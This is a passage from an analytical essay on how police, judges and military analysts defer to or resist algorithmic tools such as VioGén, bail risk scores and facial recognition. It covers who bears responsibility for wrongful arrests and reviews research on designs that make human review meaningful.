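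They resisted in two main ways: foot-dragging, which meant ignoring the tools or using them as little as possible, and obscuring the data, which left the software and managers with less complete information about what staff were doing. Neither is necessarily recorded as an override. For example, an officer who drives past the forecast area without looking at the map leaves no record of having considered and rejected a recommendation.

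Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation instead of removing it. The same could happen with VioGén, where an officer's most important decision may be whether to tick "yes" or "not known".

Dutch fieldwork shows how discretion can move to the people who pass a forecast on. Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva spent 31 months studying how the Dutch police introduced crime forecasting software (*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, 2022). Intelligence officers had to explain the forecasts to police managers but could not see how the software produced them. At first they passed the forecasts on unchanged. Later they added their own interpretations, and eventually replaced the software's predictions with their own judgment.

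Dutch managers saw police judgment presented as software output, so a manager who followed it might have appeared to defer to an algorithm while actually deferring to a colleague. In the Basque courts, by contrast, a judge may see software output presented as a police assessment. In both cases, a researcher who looked only at the final decision would misunderstand whose advice the official had followed.

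These studies do not show that officers were wrong to resist the forecasts. A forecast may add nothing to what an experienced patrol officer already knows, or it may be less accurate than that knowledge. Fieldworkers can record how people use a tool and what they say about it, but they can seldom tell which burglaries officers would have prevented by following a forecast they ignored.

### Kentucky judges who returned to old habits

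A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, although judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. Megan Stevenson examined the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases.

After a legislature required judges to look at risk scores, judges at first significantly changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits.

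Research on complacency would suggest the opposite drift, since people who use a reliable machine for years often check it less. The feedback Kentucky's judges receive may explain the difference. A judge is likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a serious crime, but never learns that a detained defendant would have caused no trouble. Over time, this makes recommendations to release look worse than they are. Stevenson's study did not test this explanation or settle whether individual judges were right to depart from the score. The study of bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city examined the second question more directly.

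Judges departed from the scores unevenly. Valdivia and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Albright, which found that in Kentucky a defendant's race influenced judges' decisions even when the score was the same. They also cite research by Stevenson and Doleac in Virginia, where sentences for rape fell after judges began to see risk scores. The scores seem to have served as a second opinion that made judges more comfortable being lenient with the lowest-risk offenders, partly because a score offers some protection from blame. An official may therefore follow a score only when it supports a decision she already wants to make.

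### Why some officials defer and others resist

No experiment has compared these settings directly, and they differ in many ways. Besides workload, three differences seem most likely to matter. The table lists them alongside what the officials reportedly did.

| | Spanish police and VioGén | American patrol officers and forecasts | Kentucky judges and bail scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who supplies the information** | The officer who receives the score | Mostly past crime records | Court staff and criminal records |
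| **What it takes to depart from the advice** | A reason that the form does not cover, and often more work afterwards | Usually nothing | A stated reason |
| **Whose expertise the tool challenges** | Often officers with little specialist training | Officers who believe they know their area | Judges used to deciding for themselves |
| **Reported behaviour** | Kept about 95% of scores | Often ignored or avoided the tool | Followed it more at first, then less |

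Heavy workloads may explain why Spanish officers defer to the automatic score, but busy decision-makers do not always defer. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that police were following 101,962 cases in 2024, up 22.3% in a year. According to a police union, some officers are responsible for more than 100 women each. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, however, had only minutes for each hearing and still regularly overrode their algorithm.

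Workload probably matters more in combination with the effort each option requires. For a Spanish officer, keeping the score is easiest, because raising it to medium triggers compulsory protective measures and earlier reassessments, often for the officer's own overstretched unit. A patrol officer who follows a forecast has to drive somewhere, so ignoring it is easiest. Two equally busy officers could therefore respond to algorithmic recommendations in opposite ways to save effort, whatever their opinion of algorithms.

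Filling in the form may also make the score feel like the officer's own conclusion. A Spanish officer has spent an hour or more turning a woman's account into answers. To reject the result, the officer would have to admit that those answers missed something important. The Colorado child welfare workers, by contrast, received scores that a machine had generated from records, and they readily complained that the scores lacked context. This explanation fits the cases, but officers who fill in a form may also have a better reason to agree with the score. If they have entered everything relevant, they may know little that the score does not already reflect.

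The requirement to justify an override seems to matter less. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason and still followed the scores less over time, perhaps because giving a brief reason takes an experienced judge little effort. The Spanish rule is more demanding because officers must rely on signs that the form does not cover. Eticas would like officers to add a professional justification whether or not they change the score, so that accepting it would also take some thought.

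Patrol officers and judges may have resisted these tools, even when using them would have been easy, because they felt their professional standing was threatened. They regard knowing their streets or assessing a defendant as central to their work, and software that does the same thing makes their experience seem less important. Many Spanish officers who take reports of partner violence have little specialist training, so they may see VioGén as help rather than a threat to their standing. But according to The New York Times, Spanish police were also sceptical of it at first and only later came to treat it as a normal part of the job.

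## Who is accountable when an official follows a wrong recommendation

On 8 January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at the Southampton home he shares with his parents. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city more than 100 miles away that he had never visited. The force had searched the Police National Database with security footage of the burglar, and the software had matched it to an old custody photograph of Choudhury, according to Wilding and Booth in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

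Hampshire officers arrested Choudhury at Thames Valley Police's request. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but the officers led him away in handcuffs. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that he spent about ten hours in a cell waiting for Thames Valley officers to question him. By his account, those officers said they knew he was not the burglar once they had looked at the footage and his picture.

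Thames Valley Police later admitted to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But a spokesperson denied that the arrest was unlawful or influenced by racial profiling, saying the investigating officers had made their own visual assessment that Choudhury matched the suspect.

The force attributed the possible bias to the software and defended the arrest by pointing to the officers. Both claims could be true, because software can put the wrong man in front of officers who then compare the faces without prejudice and still make a mistake. But by treating the software and the officers separately, the force left nobody to answer for their combined effect. The software can also return far more false matches for Asian people than for white people, and that disparity remains even if officers check every face equally carefully.

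Other decisions contributed to the arrest. The Home Office chose the software, made by the German company Cognitec. The database held Choudhury's photograph only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, argues that officers ignored the distance, Choudhury's lack of convictions and the age of the photograph, taken more than four years before the burglary. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor and presents his side, but an investigator could easily have checked all three.

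The old photograph may also have made it harder for the investigators to notice their mistake. Choudhury, who has a beard, says the burglar looked about 18 and had no facial hair. That difference was probably clearer to the officers at his door than to investigators looking at a picture of him in his early twenties. But the officers at his door were holding him for another force, which had chosen him as the suspect.

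Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, privacy and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. A Thames Valley officer told him there was no need to raise his case as part of "wider organisational learning", because facial recognition was already under review at a strategic level.

### Blame for the person closest to the decision

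*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little real control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to automation suddenly had to fly by hand. Public discussion afterwards focused heavily on the pilots' errors.

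An officer who reviews facial recognition matches could be in a similar position. The force chooses the software, the match threshold, the training and the time available for each match. If the officer approves a false match, the force can say that a human made the decision.

In September 2023, a facial recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in a different name from the banned man's, including a driving licence with his photograph. The police officer who came, Richard Jager, was new to the job and phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager took full responsibility when he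 testified in January 2026, and said that the arrest should never have happened.

Jager also testified that accepting such matches was the department's custom, and he had followed his sergeant's instruction, so he took the blame for more than his own decision. Poor training may explain why he trusted the match. But he had the driving licence in front of him, which was evidence against the match, and he invented a reason to dismiss the licence, suggesting that Killinger had conspired with somebody at the state's licensing department.

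Killinger's lawyers also want the city held liable for the arrest. An American city is not liable merely because it employs the officer. The plaintiff must show that the city's policy, custom or lack of training led to the violation. A former casino guard has declared that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were false, while the casino's security director put the rate at about 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. Court records also show that a Reno detective who concluded that the arrest was wrongful was ordered not to write a report about it. Suppressing such findings makes similar arrests harder to prevent, even if the officer apologizes.

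### How human review can excuse a flawed tool

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, but that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable. When critics object that a tool is inaccurate or biased, officials can reply that a human makes the final decision.

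British police have given this reply about both kinds of facial recognition. After the High Court ruled in the Metropolitan Police's favour in April 2026, the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, emphasised that trained operators examine live alerts before officers act, according to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*. The force's live system also produced only 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025. With so few false alerts, the case for using it hardly depends on the operators, so Green's objection is weaker there than against the database search that matched Choudhury, where police know about the software's bias and rely on reviewers to correct for it.

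Software companies can also pass responsibility to the user. St. Louis detectives steered a witness into identifying Christopher Gatlin, who is now suing both the police and Amazon's cloud computing company. The company replied that its terms forbid police departments to use its face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that it does not know how the St. Louis police used the software (Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*). The prohibition is reasonable in itself, but if the company does not check how customers use the feature, the prohibition may protect the company more than it protects people like Gatlin.

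Part of Green's argument is hard to test because researchers cannot easily find out whether a government would have rejected a tool without the promise of human review. They can, however, measure how many errors reviewers catch. Human review does some good, since operators in the early London trials dismissed 16 of 42 live alerts. That is a reason to keep reviewers, but a force that cites them in defence of a biased tool should be able to show how many of the tool's errors they catch.

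### How a recommendation can protect the official who follows it

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) points out that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. If an official releases a man who then attacks someone, the official can point to the computer's advice if it recommended release, but has to explain the decision if it recommended against it.

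Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked for this effect in a Kentucky reform that, from June 2011, made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The reform added a recommendation for those two groups but not for high-risk defendants. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level, and the method of calculating it stayed the same.

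If recommendations only inform judges, this one should have changed nothing, because it told them nothing new about a defendant. But it might also have reduced the blame that a judge could expect if a released defendant committed a crime. In Albright's model, a judge requires money when:

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct and counts the blame for it as a loss of 20 units. The expected loss from leniency is then 2 units. Requiring money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3 units. The expected loss from requiring bail is therefore 1.5 units, so the judge requires it. If a recommendation halves the blame to 10 units, the expected loss from leniency falls to 1 unit, and the judge no longer requires bail, even though the judge's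 estimate of the risk has not changed.

Albright found that decisions not to require money rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk cases. The recommendation caused only part of this increase, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased these lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

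Albright's 2024 draft compares defendants just below and just above the algorithm's threshold for high risk, which was 14 points out of 24. Defendants with 13 and 14 points were much alike, but after the June 2011 reform judges received a recommendation only for those with 13. Before the reform, being just below the threshold raised the chance of a lenient decision by 6.1 percentage points, partly because judges saw the word "moderate" instead of "high". Afterwards it raised the chance by 13.7 percentage points. The estimated effect of the recommendation is the difference, 7.6 percentage points, or 6.2 if judges had considered the risk level in only 81% of cases before the reform. Even the lower estimate is large compared with the share of defendants with 14 points who received a lenient decision, which was about 16%.

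The draft also reports a simpler test, using defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed an algorithm to see that these defendants were low-risk, but lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for this group too, from 66%.

These results are good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. They are weaker evidence that judges followed it because it protected them from blame, since Albright did not measure what judges feared. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law, because it came from the legislature. They also had to give a reason for departing from it, although telling a court officer "flight risk" by telephone was enough.

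Other evidence makes the explanation plausible. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed six people. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so the extra detention seems to have achieved little. But judges who wanted to look tough before an election might have detained more people even without an algorithm.

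The protection may also be stronger for some officials than for others. In the 2024 draft, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of the gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given these judges less political cover, though differences between the judges or their counties could also explain their weaker response.

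Protecting officials from blame can sometimes be useful. A bail judge who fears bad press may detain people who pose little danger, and a recommendation to release them can offset that fear. This protection is more worrying when software recommends an arrest, because an innocent person suffers for a mistake and the officer can say that the computer made the identification.

Elish's argument implies that officials get too much of the blame, while Albright's implies that following a recommendation may spare them some of it. Which outcome occurs probably depends on the rules. A Kentucky judge who followed the recommendation had the law's support, while police policies usually tell officers not to rely on a facial recognition match alone. An officer who relies only on a match has little formal protection, but may still expect some informal protection if colleagues and supervisors routinely do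 the same.

### What legal responsibility and good records can do

One reply to all three arguments is that officials remain legally responsible whatever the software recommends. In England and Wales, a person can sue the chief constable for an officer's unlawful arrest, and the police must justify it. Wilding and Booth report that South Wales Police recently paid damages to a black man after officers used facial recognition, wrongfully arrested him and held him for 13 hours.

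But people often receive damages without an explanation. Shaun Thompson, the community worker whom officers stopped near London Bridge, received a settlement from the Metropolitan Police and withdrew his original claim, so no court decided whether the stop had been lawful. Because the force pays the damages, an officer or a software supplier may also have little reason to change.

A more optimistic reply is that software leaves records. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that, with the right rules on record-keeping, algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than in human decisions. An officer who stops someone on a hunch may never be able to explain it, but if a facial recognition system stores the two images, the similarity score and the officer's response, an investigator can review them years later. An auditor can also compare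 thousands of these records to see whether officers accept more false matches for one ethnic group than for another.

This advantage depends on police keeping the records and disclosing them. Most forces in England and Wales could not show that they had audited enough of their searches. In Cleveland, Ohio, detectives obtained a search warrant in a murder case without telling the judge that facial recognition had led them to the suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert, or that the software had also returned other people, so the judge could not question the match. The detectives also left out a warning from the software company, Clearview AI, that its results were not admissible in court (Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*).

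A stored score also does not show why the officer agreed with it. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* reports that Pete Fussey, Daragh Murray and Amy Stevens, in evidence to a parliamentary committee, recommended that police monitor how often, and in what circumstances, people depart from a tool's advice. Those figures would be more useful if forces also recorded people's reasons and later checked whether the person or the tool had been right.

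### Whether a match alone justifies a stop or an arrest

Police in England and Wales can ask anyone a question, but they generally need reasonable grounds for suspicion to search or arrest someone. In a 2025 paper quoted by Computer Weekly, the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that a live facial recognition alert does not provide such grounds by itself, because it may be wrong. They say officers may approach the person and ask who they are, but the person does not have to answer.

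The possibility of error cannot fully justify Yeung and Li's conclusion, since suspicion requires far less than certainty. In the early London trials, most of the people officers stopped after an alert were the wrong ones, but by 2024–25 more than 99% of alerts were correct. Most people would think the police had good reason to suspect someone named by an informant who was right that often. The conclusion is therefore easier to defend for a poor system than for a very accurate one. Even a correct alert may not justify an arrest, because police do not want to arrest everyone on a watchlist.

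An officer must also take account of what happens after the alert. According to the judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist but questioned him and threatened him with arrest anyway. Computer Weekly reports that he had shown them several identity documents. The officers seem to have treated the alert as something Thompson had to disprove rather than simply believing it, but that can harm an innocent person just as much.

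In April 2026, the High Court decided that the Metropolitan Police's policy sets clear enough limits on where, why and against whom the force can use live facial recognition, but it did not settle what an alert allows an officer to do. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. When the judges contrasted the policy with an officer's "hunch", they were discussing how the force chooses crime hotspots, not how officers respond to alerts.

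Police in the United States need probable cause to arrest someone, which means enough evidence for a reasonable officer to believe that the person committed a crime. On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arresting someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

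In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran the man's face through facial recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that, judging by the pictures in the case, the two men looked little alike except that both were black and had facial hair. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

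Kilmer had signed a complaint stating that he found the photograph using "investigative tools", compared it with the video himself and concluded that the two men matched. Thames Valley defended Choudhury's arrest in a similar way. An officer's comparison can correct an obvious mistake by the software, but, like a photo lineup, it relies on the same resemblance that produced the software's match.

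Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. The ruling only allows the case to continue. At this stage the judge had to assume Osorio's account was true, so Kilmer may still win.

In the Cleveland murder case, a judge compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for probable cause without other evidence. The judge threw out the evidence police found with the warrant, including a gun, and prosecutors appealed. The comparison is useful because it lets police investigate a match without treating it as proof. It also means officers cannot escape responsibility by saying the software was usually right.

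### When a human decision counts as automated

The main EU data protection rule on automated decisions by police is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. It bans decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person, unless national law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar rule for most other organisations. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

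These rules would be easy to avoid if any human signature were enough. European data protection regulators have therefore advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Fussey, Murray and Stevens similarly warn that when police defer to an algorithm's recommendation, a human decision can become "de facto" automated.

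In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this idea to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated people's credit scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore cannot always avoid the rules by having someone else make the final decision.

The reasoning in the SCHUFA case might also apply to a police risk score that officers almost always accept, such as VioGén's. Officers using VioGén have the authority to raise a score but not to lower it. But SCHUFA concerned lending under the GDPR, and courts might treat police differently.

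Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". If Thames Valley's investigators compared the two faces properly, Choudhury's arrest would probably count as a human decision, even though they got it wrong. He would have a better argument that the decision was solely automated if they only glanced at the pictures. The arrest's legal status therefore depends on what the officers did right after the match appeared, which police records often leave out.

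### The state of British legislation

No specific statute authorised live facial recognition as of February 2026 (Garbett, 2026, *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*). Police instead rely on their general powers and must follow human rights, data protection and equality law. In December 2025 the Home Office began a public consultation on a new legal framework and said it wanted police to use the technology at "significantly greater scale". There was still no comprehensive statute by November 2026.

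Parliament could pass a law to answer questions the courts have left open, such as what an officer may do after an alert, what other evidence police need before an arrest, and which records they must give to the person they arrested. The law could also make one organisation responsible for investigating mistakes that involve several organisations, as in Choudhury's case.

### A school in Minab

The same problem arises outside policing, sometimes with far worse consequences. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the American military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence,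 over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored.

Each of these causes would point to a different failure. If the intelligence was out of date, an analyst could have carefully checked the software's output against the same records and still approved the strike. If someone had warned that the building was a school, going ahead would look much more like a commission error. If analysts had too little time to check, the commanders who set the pace would be largely responsible. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although many people presumably shared the work.

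Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly also used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public could not tell what the people who approved the strike had seen or how long they had to consider it.

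## Whether human review can be made to work

Rules that require meaningful human involvement protect people only if the human catches the algorithm's mistakes. Making officers more suspicious of software is not enough, because they may then also reject more of its correct advice. The goal, which researchers call appropriate reliance, is to follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

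In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Changes such as adding explanations improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so they are weak evidence about trained officers.

### Holding people responsible for accuracy

People who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to check the evidence first. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a flight simulation, which they reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

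By contrast, when Mosier and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the computer more and make fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, so this does not show that telling police officers they will be held to account would make them do the same.

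Accountability may matter more when a decision aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

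Accountability rules can also encourage over-reliance. If officers must justify rejecting a match but never accepting one, accepting is safer for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. The drawback is that officers would have to write reasons for accepting correct matches too.

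### Deciding before seeing the advice

An officer who has to record a judgment before seeing the software's answer must at least look at the evidence. This requirement is one kind of cognitive forcing, meaning a design that interrupts people's tendency to accept advice without thinking.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants decided first and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

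When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% of the time with immediate explanations. Yet the forcing designs did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The table converts the published averages into correct choices per 100 questions, with the middle row calculated by subtraction:

| | No AI | Immediate explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
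| **AI wrong (25 questions)** | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| **AI right (75 questions)** | 30 | 54 | 50 |
| **All 100 questions** | 42 | 56 | 57 |

The forcing designs gained about five correct answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. The loss could be due to chance. If it is real, and if people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, forcing would reduce overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. Live facial recognition alerts in London are wrong about once in 200. A police force might still use forcing to prevent a wrongful arrest, but it should know that it may miss more suspects as a result.

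Even with forcing designs, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. They also found these designs more complex than immediate explanations. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement, forcing significantly improved results when the AI was wrong only for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

These results do not show how well deciding first works by itself, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them. Other evidence is mixed. *Thinking Twice* (2026) cites Green and Chen (2019) as a sign that deciding first can help. But Hua's participants always answered before seeing the facial recognition system's answer, and those who were guessing still switched to a wrong answer a third of the time.

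*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports the least encouraging result, from a task much like using a police risk score. In an experiment with 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. One possible reason is that a person who pauses over a risk score may have nothing better to consult, whereas an officer can look at a license plate again.

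A softer version makes the first decision optional. *Thinking Twice* describes an experiment in which participants can choose whether to attempt a brain teaser before getting help from ChatGPT. Its designers wanted this step to be easy to skip, which is considerate to users but would also let a hurried officer avoid it.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations are meant to help people see when an algorithm has reasoned badly, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

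This may be why explanations did not help the Dutch officers choosing where to intercept suspects. An officer who is told that robbers prefer motorways still has no quick way to check whether these robbers took one. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, explanations also did not improve retired officers' choices of where to patrol.

An officer who is told that the jaw and nose in a facial match are similar still has to do the whole comparison. A link to a record showing that the candidate was in prison on the day of the crime would be more useful, because the officer could check it in seconds and it could rule the candidate out.

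### Training and practice with a system's errors

Training is meant to teach officers that the software makes mistakes and what those mistakes look like. It only partly helped the students in Skitka's study, and those who learned about the two kinds of error still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

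People may check a computer's advice more carefully if they have seen it fail than if they have only been told that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people practise running a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw it fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A police force could give trainees old searches in which the top candidate was innocent, then tell them who the culprit was.

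The feedback matters because people do not learn from experience alone which of their decisions were wrong. Stewart and Kukucka, who ran the simulated facial recognition search with random scores, cite research in which training in face comparison had small and inconsistent benefits. Many users get no such training. They cite an American government audit which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in comparing faces.

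Training has a better chance of correcting simple ignorance, such as that of the British investigators who did not know that a match is not evidence. In *How behavioral science interventions can disrupt the cycle of bias*, Dittmann, Dobson and Schweitzer go further, proposing training and prompts that encourage officers to think deliberately and to ask people for their side of the story. The article reports no trial of these proposals.

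### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

Once a reviewer knows that the software scored a face at 98, it is hard to judge that face as if the score were 84. Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure that controls when forensic examiners learn such information. The examiner first studies the evidence from the crime and records a judgment, and only then receives information that might bias it. The examiner must document any change of mind. In 2021, Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version that applies to other kinds of expert decision and requires people to avoid irrelevant information altogether.

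Stewart and Kukucka suggest how human review could work for facial recognition. Reviewers would see the candidates' faces one at a time and in random order, after a reminder that the culprit may not be among them. The software would hide its scores and the candidates' criminal records. A second reviewer would then examine the faces without knowing the first reviewer's answer. In a less strict version, reviewers would see the scores after recording a decision and could then revise it.

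Their experiment did not test this remedy, because no group worked with the scores hidden. Other research shows that outside information can sway experts' judgments. In a 2006 study by Dror and Charlton, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after learning that a suspect had supposedly confessed or had an alibi. Experience may offer little protection, since Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students.

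Shuffling the candidate list can help only if reviewers know it has been shuffled. The fingerprint examiners who favoured the top print on a shuffled list presumably thought the software had ranked it first. Review would also take longer, because examiners in that experiment spent the most time on the top print, whereas a reviewer who doesn't know how the software ranked the candidates has to give them all the same attention.

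Hiding the score also removes useful information. The best software compares faces more accurately than most people do, so a reviewer who never sees its score may reject a correct match that they would have accepted with it. Showing the score after the reviewer's first decision avoids this problem and leaves a record of how much the score changed the reviewer's mind.

Adding a second reviewer also means rejecting more true matches. Suppose that each reviewer accepts 80% of true matches and 10% of false ones, and that police act only if both accept. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 1% of the false matches, but also only 64% of the true ones. In practice, reviewers will often be misled by the same similar-looking faces. If the second reviewer accepts half of the false matches that the first accepted, 5% get through. A second reviewer who knows that a respected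 colleague accepted a match may reject even fewer.

### Adding faces known to be innocent

Unlike a photo lineup, a candidate list has no fillers, so whoever the reviewer picks becomes a suspect. Stewart and Kukucka describe a proposal to add fillers, meaning photos of similar-looking people who could not have committed the crime, for example because they were already dead.

This would catch some mistakes immediately and reveal how often reviewers make others. Suppose that each list has 12 real candidates and four people known to be innocent, all equally similar to the culprit. Over 100 searches, reviewers pick a known innocent person five times. There are three times as many real candidates, nearly all of them innocent too, so reviewers have probably picked about 15 innocent people from among them:

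wrong picks of real candidates ≈ picks of known innocents × (real candidates ÷ known innocents)

Police now have no comparable figure, because nobody can tell from an ordinary list whether the chosen person is innocent.

The estimate would be too low if the added faces looked less like the culprit than the real candidates do. This is a serious problem because the software searches millions of photographs, and a much smaller collection of photographs of dead people will contain fewer close lookalikes. Longer lists also make reviewers less accurate, according to research that Stewart and Kukucka cite. Fingerprint researchers have proposed the same method, but a police force would need to test it on old cases with known culprits before relying on its error rates.

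### Detroit's rules after the arrest of Robert Williams

A force can also limit what officers may do with a match that has passed review. Detroit accepted such limits after police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. After the examiner's mistaken match, a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the security footage picked Williams from a photo lineup.

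Williams sued Detroit in 2021. The suit alleged that the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The city settled in June 2024 and paid him $300,000, ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) limits how Detroit police use facial recognition. They may run searches only for suspects in serious violent crimes and the most serious kind of home burglary, so they can no longer search for a shoplifter. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match. Police may not arrest anyone or request a warrant without reliable evidence independent of the match.

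The investigator also receives a report that lists anything that might make the match unreliable, such as poor light, and includes a warning that any match will be false if the culprit's photograph is not in the database. Examiners must state when the matched photograph was taken and how many other photographs of that person are in the database. If the database holds five photographs of a man and the software matched only the oldest, the investigator has a reason to doubt the match.

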